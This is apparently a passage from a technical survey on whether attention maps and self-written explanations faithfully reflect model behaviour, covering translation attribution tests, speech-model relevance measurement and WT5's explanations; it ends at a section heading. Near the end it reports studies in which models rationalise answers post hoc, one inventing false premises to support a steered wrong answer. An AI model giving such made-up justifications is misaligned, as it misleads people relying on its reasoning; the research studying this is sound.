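In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by giving them to a second, "student" model. If a map shows which source words matter for each target word, it should help the student translate. Wiegreffe and Pinter used similar reasoning in their experiment with the simple network.

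The maps came from two trained teacher models, Marian-MT and the larger multilingual model mBART. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight ways to compute the maps, including attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, several gradient-based methods, and Value Zeroing. Value Zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the resulting representation changes. The student models had Marian-MT's architecture and trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of three language pairs.

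They rescaled the maps to numbers between 0 and 1 and combined them with the student's attention scores before the softmax step. They tried adding, multiplying and averaging the two, and replacing the scores with the map. None of these methods hides a token the way Cao and Wang's mask does. For example, multiplying scores of 2, 1 and 0 by map values of 1, 0 and 0.5 gives 2, 0 and 0. After the softmax, the second token still gets a weight of 0.11, even though the map marks it as irrelevant.

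The students also received a map at test time, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues had computed using the correct human translation. The scores therefore don't measure how well a student would translate new text, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues use them only to compare methods. The table gives BLEU scores for students with maps from Marian-MT.

| | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
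| No map | 25.82 | 27.01 | 40.68 |
| Attention map in encoder self-attention, multiplied | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Attention map in cross-attention, multiplied | 25.6 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Attention map in cross-attention, replacing the scores | 15.7 | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Best result for any map in cross-attention | 28.6 | 31.7 | 42.9 |

All 96 combinations of method, operation and language pair beat the student without a map in encoder self-attention, but only 18 did in cross-attention. The largest gain in cross-attention, from 27.01 to 31.7, came from a gradient-based method, but the gain was only half a point on chrF, which compares characters instead of words.

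This result is surprising because the maps relate source words to target words, as cross-attention does, while encoder self-attention relates source words to each other. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder benefits because it has access to the whole map at once, including the parts for words that the decoder hasn't generated yet. If so, some of the gain comes from information about the correct translation. As a check, they multiplied the encoder's scores by random maps and by nearly diagonal ones, and both lowered BLEU, by 2.1 to 4.2 points. The real maps must therefore contain something useful, but it could still be leaked information about the correct translation, which the artificial maps don't contain.

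They say it is hard to pinpoint why the maps failed in cross-attention, but their main hypothesis is a mismatch between training and decoding. In training, the student always receives the correct prefix, so each part of the map matches the word the student has to predict. At test time, the student continues its own prefix, which may differ from the human translation.

In the witch example, the map would follow the order of "Llegó la bruja verde". Suppose the student instead begins the equally correct "La bruja verde llegó". For the second word it needs "witch", but the map points to "The". For the third it needs "green", but the map points to "witch". The student has learned to rely on the map, which is now wrong at every step.

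Cao and Wang's results fit this hypothesis. Their mask marks the same words as important throughout the summary, so it can't become misaligned with what the model has written. Giving the student the correct prefix at test time as well would test the hypothesis directly. If the maps then helped in cross-attention, the mismatch would be the likely cause.

The way the maps enter the calculation may be another problem. Scores replaced by a map all lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most 2.72 times the smallest. In a sentence of 20 tokens, even a perfect map, with a 1 for the right word and 0 for the others, would give that word a weight of only 0.13. The decoder would receive nearly an average of the whole sentence. In the Arabic–English model, six of the eight methods scored between 13.7 and 14.5 when they replaced the cross-attention scores, although their results in the encoder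 were far apart. This also suggests that the poor results reflect the procedure more than the quality of the explanations.

The good scores in the encoder are also hard to interpret. To get closer to measuring faithfulness, Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the teacher's own translations in place of the human ones. For German–English, an attention map raised the student's BLEU score against the teacher's translations from 54.55 to 75.4. But a map can help a student reproduce a translation without showing how the teacher produced it. An accurate word alignment from a separate program might help just as much, even though the teacher never used it.

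Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained another Transformer to reconstruct the maps from sentence pairs. The better it identified a map type's three most important source tokens for each target token, the more that type had helped the student (correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97 for the Marian-MT maps). A method may therefore do well in this test because its maps are easy for a Transformer to learn, rather than because they are faithful to the teacher.

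## Speech recognition: comparing cross-attention with measured input relevance

Giving attention maps to a student model tests them only indirectly. A more direct test is to measure which parts of the input affect a model's output and compare the result with its attention weights. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* and concluded that cross-attention captures about half of what matters in the input. Their measurements are valuable but don't support the figure of one half.

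### What speech systems use cross-attention for

The encoder of a speech model reads a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. In the models of Papi and colleagues, the spectrogram has 80 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder shortens this sequence to one vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio. The decoder works as it does in translation. Since the encoder vectors follow the order of the recording, a cross-attention weight seems to correspond to a moment in it.

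Developers use cross-attention to work out when someone said each word. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, doesn't produce word-level times by default, so developers derive them from its cross-attention weights. They arrange the weights in a grid with tokens along one side and time along the other. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the path through the grid with the highest total attention, among paths that never move backward in time.

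Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024), in *CrisperWhisper*, found that word timings taken from Whisper's cross-attention are inaccurate around pauses. Whisper's tokens include the space before each word, so in "This is a long pause", any silence before "long" counts as part of that word. They made the space a separate token and trained the model further. On 200 synthetic recordings with hand-marked times, the F1 score rose from 74.7 to 84.7 with a tolerance of 0.2 seconds.

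Attention can also align a whole transcript with its audio, but *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (Yeh, Meng and Tang, 2025) found that most of the 384 cross-attention heads in Whisper's medium-sized model are no use for this. Yeh, Meng and Tang let Whisper transcribe a recording, then ran the decoder again on the same words spelled out letter by letter, so that "She had your dark suit" became 22 tokens instead of five. With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, the best head for each recording had an F1 score of 90.4, compared with 91.0 for a specialized alignment program, but finding that head required the true word boundaries. Without them, averaging the ten heads with the most concentrated weights gave a score of 80.7. As with some of the translation aligners, these weights come from a second run that played no part in producing the words.

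Training a model on word boundaries can give more precise word times. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) trained Whisper to output start and end times directly, using 47 hours of speech in which people had marked the word boundaries. The average error on clean recordings of read English was about 10.5 milliseconds. Training only the decoder gave worse results on every test set, which suggests that the encoder also had to learn where words begin and end.

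*Attention as a Guide for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Papi, Negri and Turchi, 2023) introduced EDAtt, a rule that uses cross-attention to decide when a simultaneous translation system should output a word. If the next word's attention is heavily on the most recent audio, the system waits, because the speaker may not have finished the relevant phrase. In the paper's example, the model first predicts "Ich werde reden" ("I will talk"). The system outputs "Ich werde" but holds back "reden" because its attention is on the newest audio. After receiving more speech, it continues with "über Klima sprechen" ("talk about climate").

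EDAtt outputs a word only if the attention weights on the last few encoder vectors add up to less than a threshold. With two vectors and a threshold of 0.2, it would output the word if the weights were 0.03 and 0.05, but wait if they were 0.3 and 0.4. Before applying this rule, Papi, Negri and Turchi removed the last vector and rescaled the other weights, because the last vector attracted a lot of attention whatever the length of the recording, much as the end token does in text translation.

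Related rules remain in use. *AlignAtt* (Papi, Turchi and Negri, 2023) uses the position with the highest attention for each word, and *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models* (2025) describes a competition system that combines this rule with Whisper. *DOA* (2026) extends the rule to decoder-only speech models, which have no cross-attention, by using the part of their self-attention that goes to the audio.

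All of these applications only need attention to point to roughly the right moment, whether or not the sound there caused the model to output the word. Good timestamps are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Measuring relevance by masking the audio

Papi and colleagues studied three models. The smallest has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The other two, with 474 million and 878 million parameters, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings are speeches from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

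The relevance measure comes from *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024). The method first divides the spectrogram into small patches of similar energy, so that the patches follow the shapes of the sounds. It then masks a random subset of the patches, half of them on average, and measures how the model's next-token probabilities change while the target prefix stays fixed. It repeats this 20,000 times for each recording. Masked patches are set to zero, the recording's average energy after normalization. Many speech models are already trained on input with such masks, so the masked recordings differ less from their training data than they otherwise might.

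The size of a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v) / P′(v))

where P(v) is the original probability of token v, P′(v) is its probability after masking, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model gives "options" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. A mask that changes these to 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37, while one that changes them to 0.88 and 0.12 has a divergence of only 0.002. The relevance of a patch is the average divergence over all the runs that masked it. Other patches are also missing in each of those runs, but they vary at random, so their effects should largely average out.

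SPES makes a separate map for the target prefix by masking earlier output tokens. Fucci and colleagues found, for example, that a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one, and that "years" often depends on a number before it. Cross-attention has no weights for the prefix, so Papi and colleagues compared it only with the maps for the audio.

They also repeated the procedure on the encoder's output, setting whole encoder vectors to zero. The resulting maps show which vectors the decoder depends on, regardless of which sounds their information came from. If cross-attention matches these maps better than it matches the audio maps, context mixing in the encoder could be the reason.

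### Correlations with attention

A relevance map of the audio covers time and frequency, while attention covers only time. Papi and colleagues therefore kept the highest relevance value in each 40-millisecond step. They then computed the Pearson correlation between attention and relevance over all output tokens and time steps in a recording. This correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

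Single heads correlated poorly with audio relevance. In the smallest model, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 across 48 heads. Averaging the heads in a layer helped a lot. The eight heads in the last layer scored between 0.32 and 0.52 individually, but their average scored 0.59. This would happen if the heads share some information about relevance but each adds different noise. The first two layers remained weak even after averaging, at 0.11 and 0.18.

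The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task | Parameters | Audio relevance | Encoder-output relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 125 million | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | 474 million | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | 878 million | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | 474 million | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | 878 million | 0.544 | 0.573 |
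| English to Italian | 474 million | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian | 878 million | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Italian to English | 474 million | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | 878 million | 0.492 | 0.633 |

Cross-attention matches encoder-output relevance better than input relevance in every row, by 0.03 to 0.18. Papi and colleagues attribute the difference to context mixing and estimate its influence at 6.6% to 16.7%. It isn't clear how they calculated this range, since the drop from 0.752 to 0.577 in the first row is 23%.

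Context mixing probably explains part of the gap, but the two kinds of maps also differ in other ways. A ten-second recording has about 250 encoder vectors, while SPES may divide its spectrogram into as many as 4,500 patches. With the same number of masking runs, the estimates for the patches are likely to be noisier, which would lower the correlation even without context mixing. The correlation also depends on how the frequency dimension is removed. On separate development data, averaging the relevance in each time step instead of taking the highest value lowered the correlation from 0.572 to 0.459, a difference as large as many of the gaps in the table.

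Cross-attention is far from a perfect match for measured relevance even at the encoder's output, where context mixing in the encoder can't interfere. The translation experiments give reason to expect this, since masking accounts for the value vectors and the rest of the decoder, which attention weights leave out.

### The deletion test

Papi and colleagues also compared the explanations with a deletion test, which doesn't use correlation. The test removes the parts of the spectrogram that an explanation ranks highest, first 5%, then 10% and so on, and has the model transcribe what remains. Each step records the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. If the highest-ranked parts are the important ones, errors should rise quickly. The score is the area under the error curve, with a maximum of 100. Fucci and colleagues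 had already used this test on English transcription, where SPES scored 92.5 and a method that masks single cells of the spectrogram at random scored 71.4.

For the smallest model in the attention study, the results were:

| Explanation | What the test removes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | Whole time steps | 41.2 |
| Relevance map, reduced to time | Whole time steps | 52.9 |
| Full relevance map | Patches of time and frequency | 91.3 |

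The comparison between 41.2 and 52.9 is the fairest, because both figures come from removing whole slices of time. Of the 50-point gap between attention and the full map, 38 points come from reducing the map to time. The full map can target the frequencies that carry speech throughout the recording, while attention and the reduced map cover only time. For example, Fucci and colleagues found that the relevant frequencies for "so" included those above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of the "s" is, while relevance for "no" peaked around 300 hertz.

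The score of 41.2 is hard to judge by itself because Papi and colleagues don't report a score for removing time steps at random. If the error rate rose in a straight line from the model's usual 9.5% to 100%, the score would be about 55. Attention's score is well below that, so most of the increase in errors came late, after the test had removed many of the steps with the most attention. The test also somewhat favors SPES, because SPES builds its maps by setting parts of the spectrogram to zero, as the test does.

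Attention is much faster to obtain than the relevance maps. The models compute it anyway when they transcribe or translate, which took between 2.5 and 6.5 minutes for a test set on one graphics processor. The relevance maps took about 27 hours for the smallest model (roughly 650 times as long), three to four days for the middle one and six to eight days for the largest.

### Whether attention is half an explanation

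The "half" in the title comes from reading a correlation of about 0.5 as 50% of the input's relevance, but a correlation doesn't measure a share. Suppose two time steps are equally relevant, the rest are irrelevant, and attention falls entirely on one of the two. By any ordinary reading, attention captures half of the relevance. The correlation would be 0.58 in a recording with four time steps and 0.70 in one with 100, just because the longer recording has more irrelevant steps where the two maps match.

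The square of a correlation is the proportion of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. For the averaged attention in the table, the squares run from about 0.24 to 0.40 for the audio and from 0.27 to 0.57 for the encoder's output. For the audio, "a quarter to two fifths of the variance" would be closer to the evidence than "half". Even that describes only how well two maps match, not how much of the model's behavior attention explains.

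The relevance maps are also estimates, and Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver reference" because no true answer is available. Random error in the maps lowers their correlation with any explanation. For example, if two independent runs of SPES correlated at 0.81, an explanation that matched the true relevance exactly could be expected to reach only 0.9. Papi and colleagues don't report running SPES twice on the same recordings, which would reveal this limit and help in interpreting the 0.75 in particular.

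Squaring the correlations makes attention look worse, and allowing for error in the maps makes it look better, so there is no obvious way to correct the 50% figure. The comparisons within the study are more reliable. Averaged attention matches relevance better than single heads do, later layers match it better than the first ones, and attention is closer to encoder-output relevance than to audio relevance in all nine rows. The deletion test also indicates that attention misses information, even about time. Averaged attention from the later layers is therefore a reasonable quick guide to which part of a recording to examine, but a poor substitute for measuring relevance.

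This doesn't contradict the finding that some Whisper heads align words very well. Yeh and colleagues looked for heads that mark where a word is, and a model may recognize a word partly from the sounds around it. Their results show the difference between locating a word and measuring which sounds influenced the model. They computed alignments from gradients, which measure influence more directly, and these did no better than averaged attention (63.2 against 64.0).

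### Why one word instead of another

The SPES maps used in the attention study show what affects a prediction as a whole, but not why the model chose a particular word over a specific alternative. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) adapted SPES to explain such choices. In one of their examples, an English speaker says "I was curious about that, too", and the Italian translation must use either "curiosa", for a woman, or "curioso", for a man. The English words don't determine the choice, but the speaker's voice might influence it.

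The usual way to score such a contrast is to take how much masking lowers the probability of the chosen word and subtract how much it lowers the probability of the alternative. Conti and colleagues instead compared the chosen word's share of the two probabilities before and after masking:

score = p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p′(t) / (p′(t) + p′(f))

Here t is the chosen word, f is the alternative, and p′ is a probability after masking.

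For example, suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.60 and "curioso" 0.02. Masking the sound of "curious" lowers both by 90%, to 0.06 and 0.002. Masking a cue in the speaker's voice changes them to 0.40 and 0.20. The usual score is 0.52 for the word and 0.38 for the voice, so the word looks more important. The new formula gives the voice 0.30 and the word 0, because hearing "curious" is necessary for either translation but doesn't favor the feminine one.

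Conti and colleagues tested both scores on 975 words in English-to-French translation. Maps from the usual score correlated at 0.93 with ordinary SPES maps, so they were hardly contrastive. The correlation for the new score was 0.33.

They then removed the highest-ranked parts of the audio and recorded how often the model still produced one of the two forms, and how often it switched between them. With the usual score, the model produced one of the forms in fewer than 20% of cases after they removed 2% of the audio. With the new score, it still did so in more than 30% of cases after they removed 20%. When they removed the top 5%, more than 70% of the feminine words that still appeared in either form switched to masculine. This is good evidence that the maps showed which parts of the audio the choice of gender depended on, though it leaves out the cases where the model wrote something else.

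Switches from masculine to feminine leveled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine may be the model's default, in which case there may be no particular sound to remove. The training data had twice as many male as female speakers. In models with a different type of encoder, the two rates were closer together. A follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), reports that hiding 1% to 20% of the highest-ranked audio reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples across languages and models.

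Cross-attention couldn't have provided such an explanation, because its weights don't differ between "curiosa" and "curioso".

### Weighting heads by their focus

Another approach is to improve the attention maps themselves. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, developed a method called LEAF-X that gives more weight to heads with focused attention. It measures focus with entropy, which is zero when all the attention is on one time step and highest when attention is spread evenly. For a recording with T time steps, a head with entropy H gets the weight

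w = (1 − H / ln T)^(1/τ)

where τ is a setting that was best at 1. With four time steps, a head with attention of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gets a weight of 0.88. A head with 0.25 on every step gets a weight of zero, whereas in a plain average it would count as much as the other.

The full LEAF-X method has three more steps. It multiplies each attention weight by how sensitive the token's probability is to that weight, then combines the results across layers. It also switches off each layer's cross-attention and measures how much the token's probability drops. Layers with a larger drop count for more in the final map.

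Ranjan and colleagues compared LEAF-X with seven other methods on Whisper's large model. One of these, SaCo, combines attention with gradients. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Overlap with word times (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| LEAF-X without entropy weights | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| LEAF-X without testing layers | 0.48 | 0.69 |
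| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 |

All the scores are rescaled, so they can't be compared with the deletion scores of Papi and colleagues. LEAF-X clearly improves on raw attention, and the entropy weights account for most of the gain. Its lead over SaCo on the deletion test is less certain, because Ranjan and colleagues estimate that this score varies by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs. The overlap with word times compares each map with automatic alignments, so it measures whether the map points to the expected place, not whether it is faithful. Results were similar for Canary-Qwen, a decoder-only speech model.

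A focused head may, however, have little influence. A head that puts all its attention on the last time step has zero entropy and would get the highest possible weight, even if its value vector there adds almost nothing. The sensitivity step may not correct this, because LEAF-X then rescales each head's weights to sum to one, which discards how strongly the head affects the token overall. Testing the layers could reveal a layer full of such heads, but not one such head among useful ones. LEAF-X also assigns each encoder vector to its own moment in the recording, ignoring any information that context mixing has brought in from other moments.

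SPES wasn't among the seven other methods, so it is unknown how much of the gap between attention and measured relevance LEAF-X closes. The simplest version of LEAF-X needs only one run of the model, and testing layers adds at most one run per layer for each token, far fewer than the 20,000 runs SPES uses for the audio. Applying LEAF-X to the three models Papi and colleagues studied would show whether its maps match the relevance maps better than a plain average of the heads does.

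## WT5: training T5 to explain its answers

Unlike cross-attention weights, a self-explanation can give a reason for choosing one answer over another. T5 learned to write such reasons from examples written by people. Many came from e-SNLI, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built by adding explanations to about 570,000 pairs of sentences. In the dataset's task, natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

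In one example, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is "contradiction", and the annotator's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Annotators saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered for it, and then wrote their explanation. They were therefore justifying a given answer rather than recording how they had reached one. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations and found errors in 9.6% overall and in nearly 20% of those for entailment, where annotators often mentioned only one of several points or just repeated the premise.

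A second dataset, CoS-E, has explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected one explanation per question, also from people who knew the answer. Some explanations are sensible, but many are poor. For a question about what a girl thinks boys have, the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, note that about 20% of the explanations in a later version come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question.

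### Explanations as ordinary output

WT5, short for "Why, T5?", is a version of T5 that Narang and colleagues trained on e-SNLI, CoS-E and two other datasets. As in the movie review example, the input starts with "explain", and the target is the label followed by "explanation:" and the reason. The model has no special component for explanations. Examples without a human explanation leave out "explain" and have only the label as the target. Both kinds of example can go into the same training run.

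| Training example | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| With a reason | explain nli premise: … hypothesis: … | contradiction explanation: Holds a stick implies … |
| Without a reason | nli premise: … hypothesis: … | contradiction |

The loss is the usual one for T5. For an example with an explanation, it adds up to

L = −ln p(y | x) − Σₖ ln p(eₖ | x, y, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁)

where x is the input, y is the label and e₁, e₂ and so on are the tokens after it. An example without an explanation has only the first term. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and each of 15 explanation tokens a probability of 0.5. The label then contributes 0.1 to the loss and the explanation 10.4. Camburu and colleagues had trained separate components for labels and explanations, and they weighted the two losses to correct for this imbalance. Narang and colleagues didn't, and the labels hardly suffered.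 The largest WT5, with 11 billion parameters, set a new record on e-SNLI and came within about a point of the best earlier results on CoS-E and on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset.

The encoder also reads the word "explain", so its vectors may differ slightly from those for the same input without that word. An explanation therefore applies to the label from the same run. If a user gets a label first and asks for an explanation in a second run, the explanation may be for a different computation from the one that produced the first label.

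### Accuracy and human ratings

For each dataset, Narang and colleagues showed people 100 examples with the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. Five people rated each example, and an explanation counted as correct if most of them said it did. Raters also judged the datasets' own explanations. The table below gives results for the 11-billion-parameter model as percentages, except in the accuracy column for MultiRC, which gives an F1 score.

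| Dataset | Task | Accuracy | WT5's explanations rated correct | Dataset's own explanations rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Inference | 92.3 | 90 | 78 |
| CoS-E | Everyday knowledge | 82.7 | 30 | 16 |
| Movie Reviews | Sentiment | 99.0 | 94 | 99 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 86.6 | 50 | 51 |

In Movie Reviews and MultiRC, an explanation is a set of passages copied from the input. Raters saw one passage at a time, so the ratings don't account for passages the model wrongly left out. Rating passages separately may also be why only half of MultiRC's own explanations passed, since its questions often need several sentences and one alone may not justify the answer.

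Each rating used 100 examples, so the margin of error is about 10 points for the 12-point lead on e-SNLI and about 12 points for the 14-point lead on CoS-E. The leads are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

These results also don't show that WT5 explains better than people do. On CoS-E, WT5 beat human explanations of very low quality, and raters still rejected 70% of its explanations. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) show how much such comparisons depend on the quality of the human explanations. They gave GPT-3, a decoder-only model, the correct answers and a few well-written sample explanations, then had people compare its explanations with those in existing datasets. People preferred GPT-3's in 78.9% of comparisons with CoS-E and the human ones in 7.2%. Against ECQA, which has more careful explanations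 for the same kind of question, the two nearly tied, 45.7% to 44.5%. On e-SNLI, people preferred the human explanations, 49.6% to 40.7%.

The lead on e-SNLI must have a different cause, since the dataset's explanations are mostly sound. A model trained on half a million of them probably learns their typical form without individual annotators' mistakes. That would make its explanations more consistent but not more insightful.

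Automatic scores are even less informative here. On CoS-E, WT5's explanations scored 5.17 BLEU against the dataset's explanations, while explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote scored 0.51. They concluded that the model had probably learned some of each dataset's quirks.

Hase and colleagues collected ratings for explanations from several T5 models and from people, and tested what predicted a high rating. The best predictor was whether another model could guess the answer from the explanation alone, so an explanation can get a high rating partly because it reveals the answer.

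### Learning from 100 explanations

Human explanations are expensive to collect, so Narang and colleagues tested how many WT5 needs. They kept all the labels in each training set but removed most of the explanations. With only 100 explanations left, the model's label accuracy on e-SNLI was about the same as before. Its BLEU score for explanations fell but stayed above the best earlier system's 27.6. On CoS-E, the BLEU score didn't fall. The reference explanations there are so poor that BLEU alone means little, but Narang and colleagues also read the output and found it similar in quality.

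Learning to copy passages took far more training data. With 100 explanations, the scores on Movie Reviews dropped almost to zero, and MultiRC needed about 10,000 explanations. Narang and colleagues suggest that listing many passages is harder to learn than writing one sentence.

Later work supports the finding for written explanations. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained a T5 model with the same output format and tested it on unfamiliar datasets. Human raters gave its explanations an average of 0.679 out of 1 when it was trained on 64 selected e-SNLI examples per label, and 0.678 when it was trained on all of e-SNLI. Ratings were lowest where the model had to check a summary against a long news article.

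### Transfer to datasets without explanations

WT5 can also explain its answers on a dataset that has no explanations. Narang and colleagues mixed e-SNLI with MNLI, which covers a wider range of texts but has only labels. Raters accepted 82% of the explanations for MNLI. In one example, the premise is that someone passed instructions to pilots, and the hypothesis is that the instructions were about how to engage. WT5 produced the label "neutral" and the explanation "The instructions could be about anything, not necessarily how to engage." When Narang and colleagues did the same with Movie Reviews and a larger set of film reviews from IMDb, raters accepted 94% of the explanations.

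This was a large improvement. Camburu and colleagues applied their recurrent model to MNLI in 2018 and judged only 1.92% of its explanations correct, counting just the examples it labeled correctly. But their model hadn't trained on MNLI's labels, and they graded the explanations themselves.

Moving to a different task was harder. Narang and colleagues had to make the inputs of the two datasets look alike to get explanations for CoS-E from a model whose training explanations all came from e-SNLI, and even then the model didn't always produce an explanation. In one case where it did, the question was where to get a bass fiddle, and the model generated the answer "music store" and the explanation that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

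Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations*, tested whether a few explanations for the new task would help. They used a T5 model with 220 million parameters, e-SNLI as the source of explanations, and two new tasks with many labels but only 50 explanations each. In WinoGrande, the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. For example, it must choose between fields and forests in a sentence saying that geese would rather nest in fields than in forests because predators are easy to see in one of them. In ComVE, the model picks which of two statements makes no sense.

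The WT5 paper compares several ways of ordering the training. Three people rated each explanation "yes" (full credit), "weak yes" (two thirds), "weak no" (one third) or "no" (none). Only explanations for correct answers count toward the score.

| Training | WinoGrande | ComVE |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI and new labels, no new explanations (best of two versions) | 8.7 | 28.9 |
| New labels and 50 explanations, no e-SNLI (best of two versions) | 35.9 | 31.4 |
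| Everything mixed together | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| e-SNLI first, then new labels mixed with the 50 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| e-SNLI mixed with new labels, then the 50 | 44.1 | 40.6 |
| e-SNLI, then new labels, then the 50 | 41.9 | 48.5 |

The 50 explanations made a large difference, especially on WinoGrande. They worked best in a final training stage of their own, perhaps because they otherwise have little effect among tens of thousands of examples with only labels. Adding e-SNLI also helped, but on WinoGrande only when the 50 explanations had their own stage.

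Even the best scores are below 50, and many of the accepted explanations are uninformative. On ComVE, Yordanov and colleagues found that the correct explanations either repeated the sensible statement or negated the other statement. For example, the model's explanation for choosing "burn" over "cool" was "The fire will burn you if you touch it."

### What follows from writing the label first

None of these ratings show whether the explanation had anything to do with how the model chose its label. The order of generation settles part of the question. WT5's probability for a whole output splits into two factors:

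p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The first factor doesn't contain e, so the words of the explanation can't have caused the label.

The label and the explanation can still share causes, because the encoder runs once and the decoder uses the same encoder vectors for both. When the decoder writes the explanation, its self-attention also has access to the internal vectors it computed when it chose the label. The explanation could therefore describe that choice accurately. But training only penalizes the explanation for differing from what an annotator wrote, and the decoder can match the annotator by working from the input and the label again, without using its earlier computation.

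The argument holds strictly for greedy decoding, which Narang and colleagues used for their main results, but Yordanov and colleagues used beam search, which compares longer outputs. Suppose "neutral" has a probability of 0.50 and "contradiction" 0.45, but the best explanation for "neutral" has a probability of 0.10 and the best one for "contradiction" 0.20. The joint probabilities are 0.05 and 0.09, so beam search could return "contradiction" because its explanation is more probable. Even then, the choice depends on how probable the explanation's wording is, not on whether the reason it gives is true.

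Training on explanations may also change how a model chooses labels in general, because both tasks use the same parameters. Any such change would come from the training data, not from the explanation a user reads.

### Writing the explanation first

If the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer. Rajani and colleagues call this order "reasoning" and the reverse "rationalization". They had one model write an explanation and gave it to a second model along with the question. On questions with three choices, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. When they replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, so the second model was using the explanations.

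But on a harder version with five choices, accuracy was 55.7% with explanations and 56.7% without. For many of the wrong answers, the explanation contained the correct choice, but the second model picked another.

Camburu and colleagues tried a stricter design, in which the second model receives only the explanation. The label must then depend on the explanation's text, but it may not depend on the reason the text gives. Many e-SNLI explanations reveal the label by their phrasing, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …", which usually goes with "neutral". A classifier given only the human explanations got 96.8% of labels right. The first model could therefore compute a label first and pass it to the second through the wording of the explanation.

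A single model that writes its explanation first can also settle on an answer before it writes the explanation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a simple probe to predict a language model's final answer from its internal vectors before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the vectors along the probe's direction made the model change its answer. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it.

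This may depend on the task. In a synthetic multi-step puzzle, a probe in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) identified the final answer before the reasoning began only 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance. The model may have formed its answer while writing the reasoning, though the result doesn't prove that the answer depended on the text.

Explaining first also doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared explaining first with answering first in two older models. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered first, and Gemini-1.5 showed no significant difference.

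### Support for a label and its cause

Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model might simply "make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Their ratings can't rule this out, because they measure whether an explanation supports the label, not whether it reflects what led the model to that label.

In one of WT5's e-SNLI examples, the premise describes someone getting ready to bowl and the hypothesis is "A person is napping on the couch." WT5 answered "contradiction" and explained that nobody can do both at once. This justifies the label well, but WT5 could have chosen the label because of "napping" alone, then used both sentences to write the explanation. Words like "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions in this dataset, and a model that never sees the premise can get 67% of labels right.

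Camburu and colleagues found that such shortcuts help far less with explanations than with labels. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 explanations. A good explanation therefore requires the premise, but WT5 can use different information for the label and the explanation, so a good explanation isn't evidence that it used the premise to choose the label.

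The WinoGrande results illustrate how a guess can come with a well-rated explanation. The model with the highest explanation score, 44.1, answered only 56% of the two-choice questions correctly. If it knew 12 answers out of 100 and guessed the rest, it would get about 44 more right by luck. Even if its explanations for all 12 known answers got full marks, they would account for only 21 of the 44.1 points, so the rest would have to come from explanations of lucky guesses. To find out whether a label and its explanation depend on the same things, researchers need to disturb the model or its input and track how the label and explanation change.

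## T5: testing whether the explanation and the answer are linked

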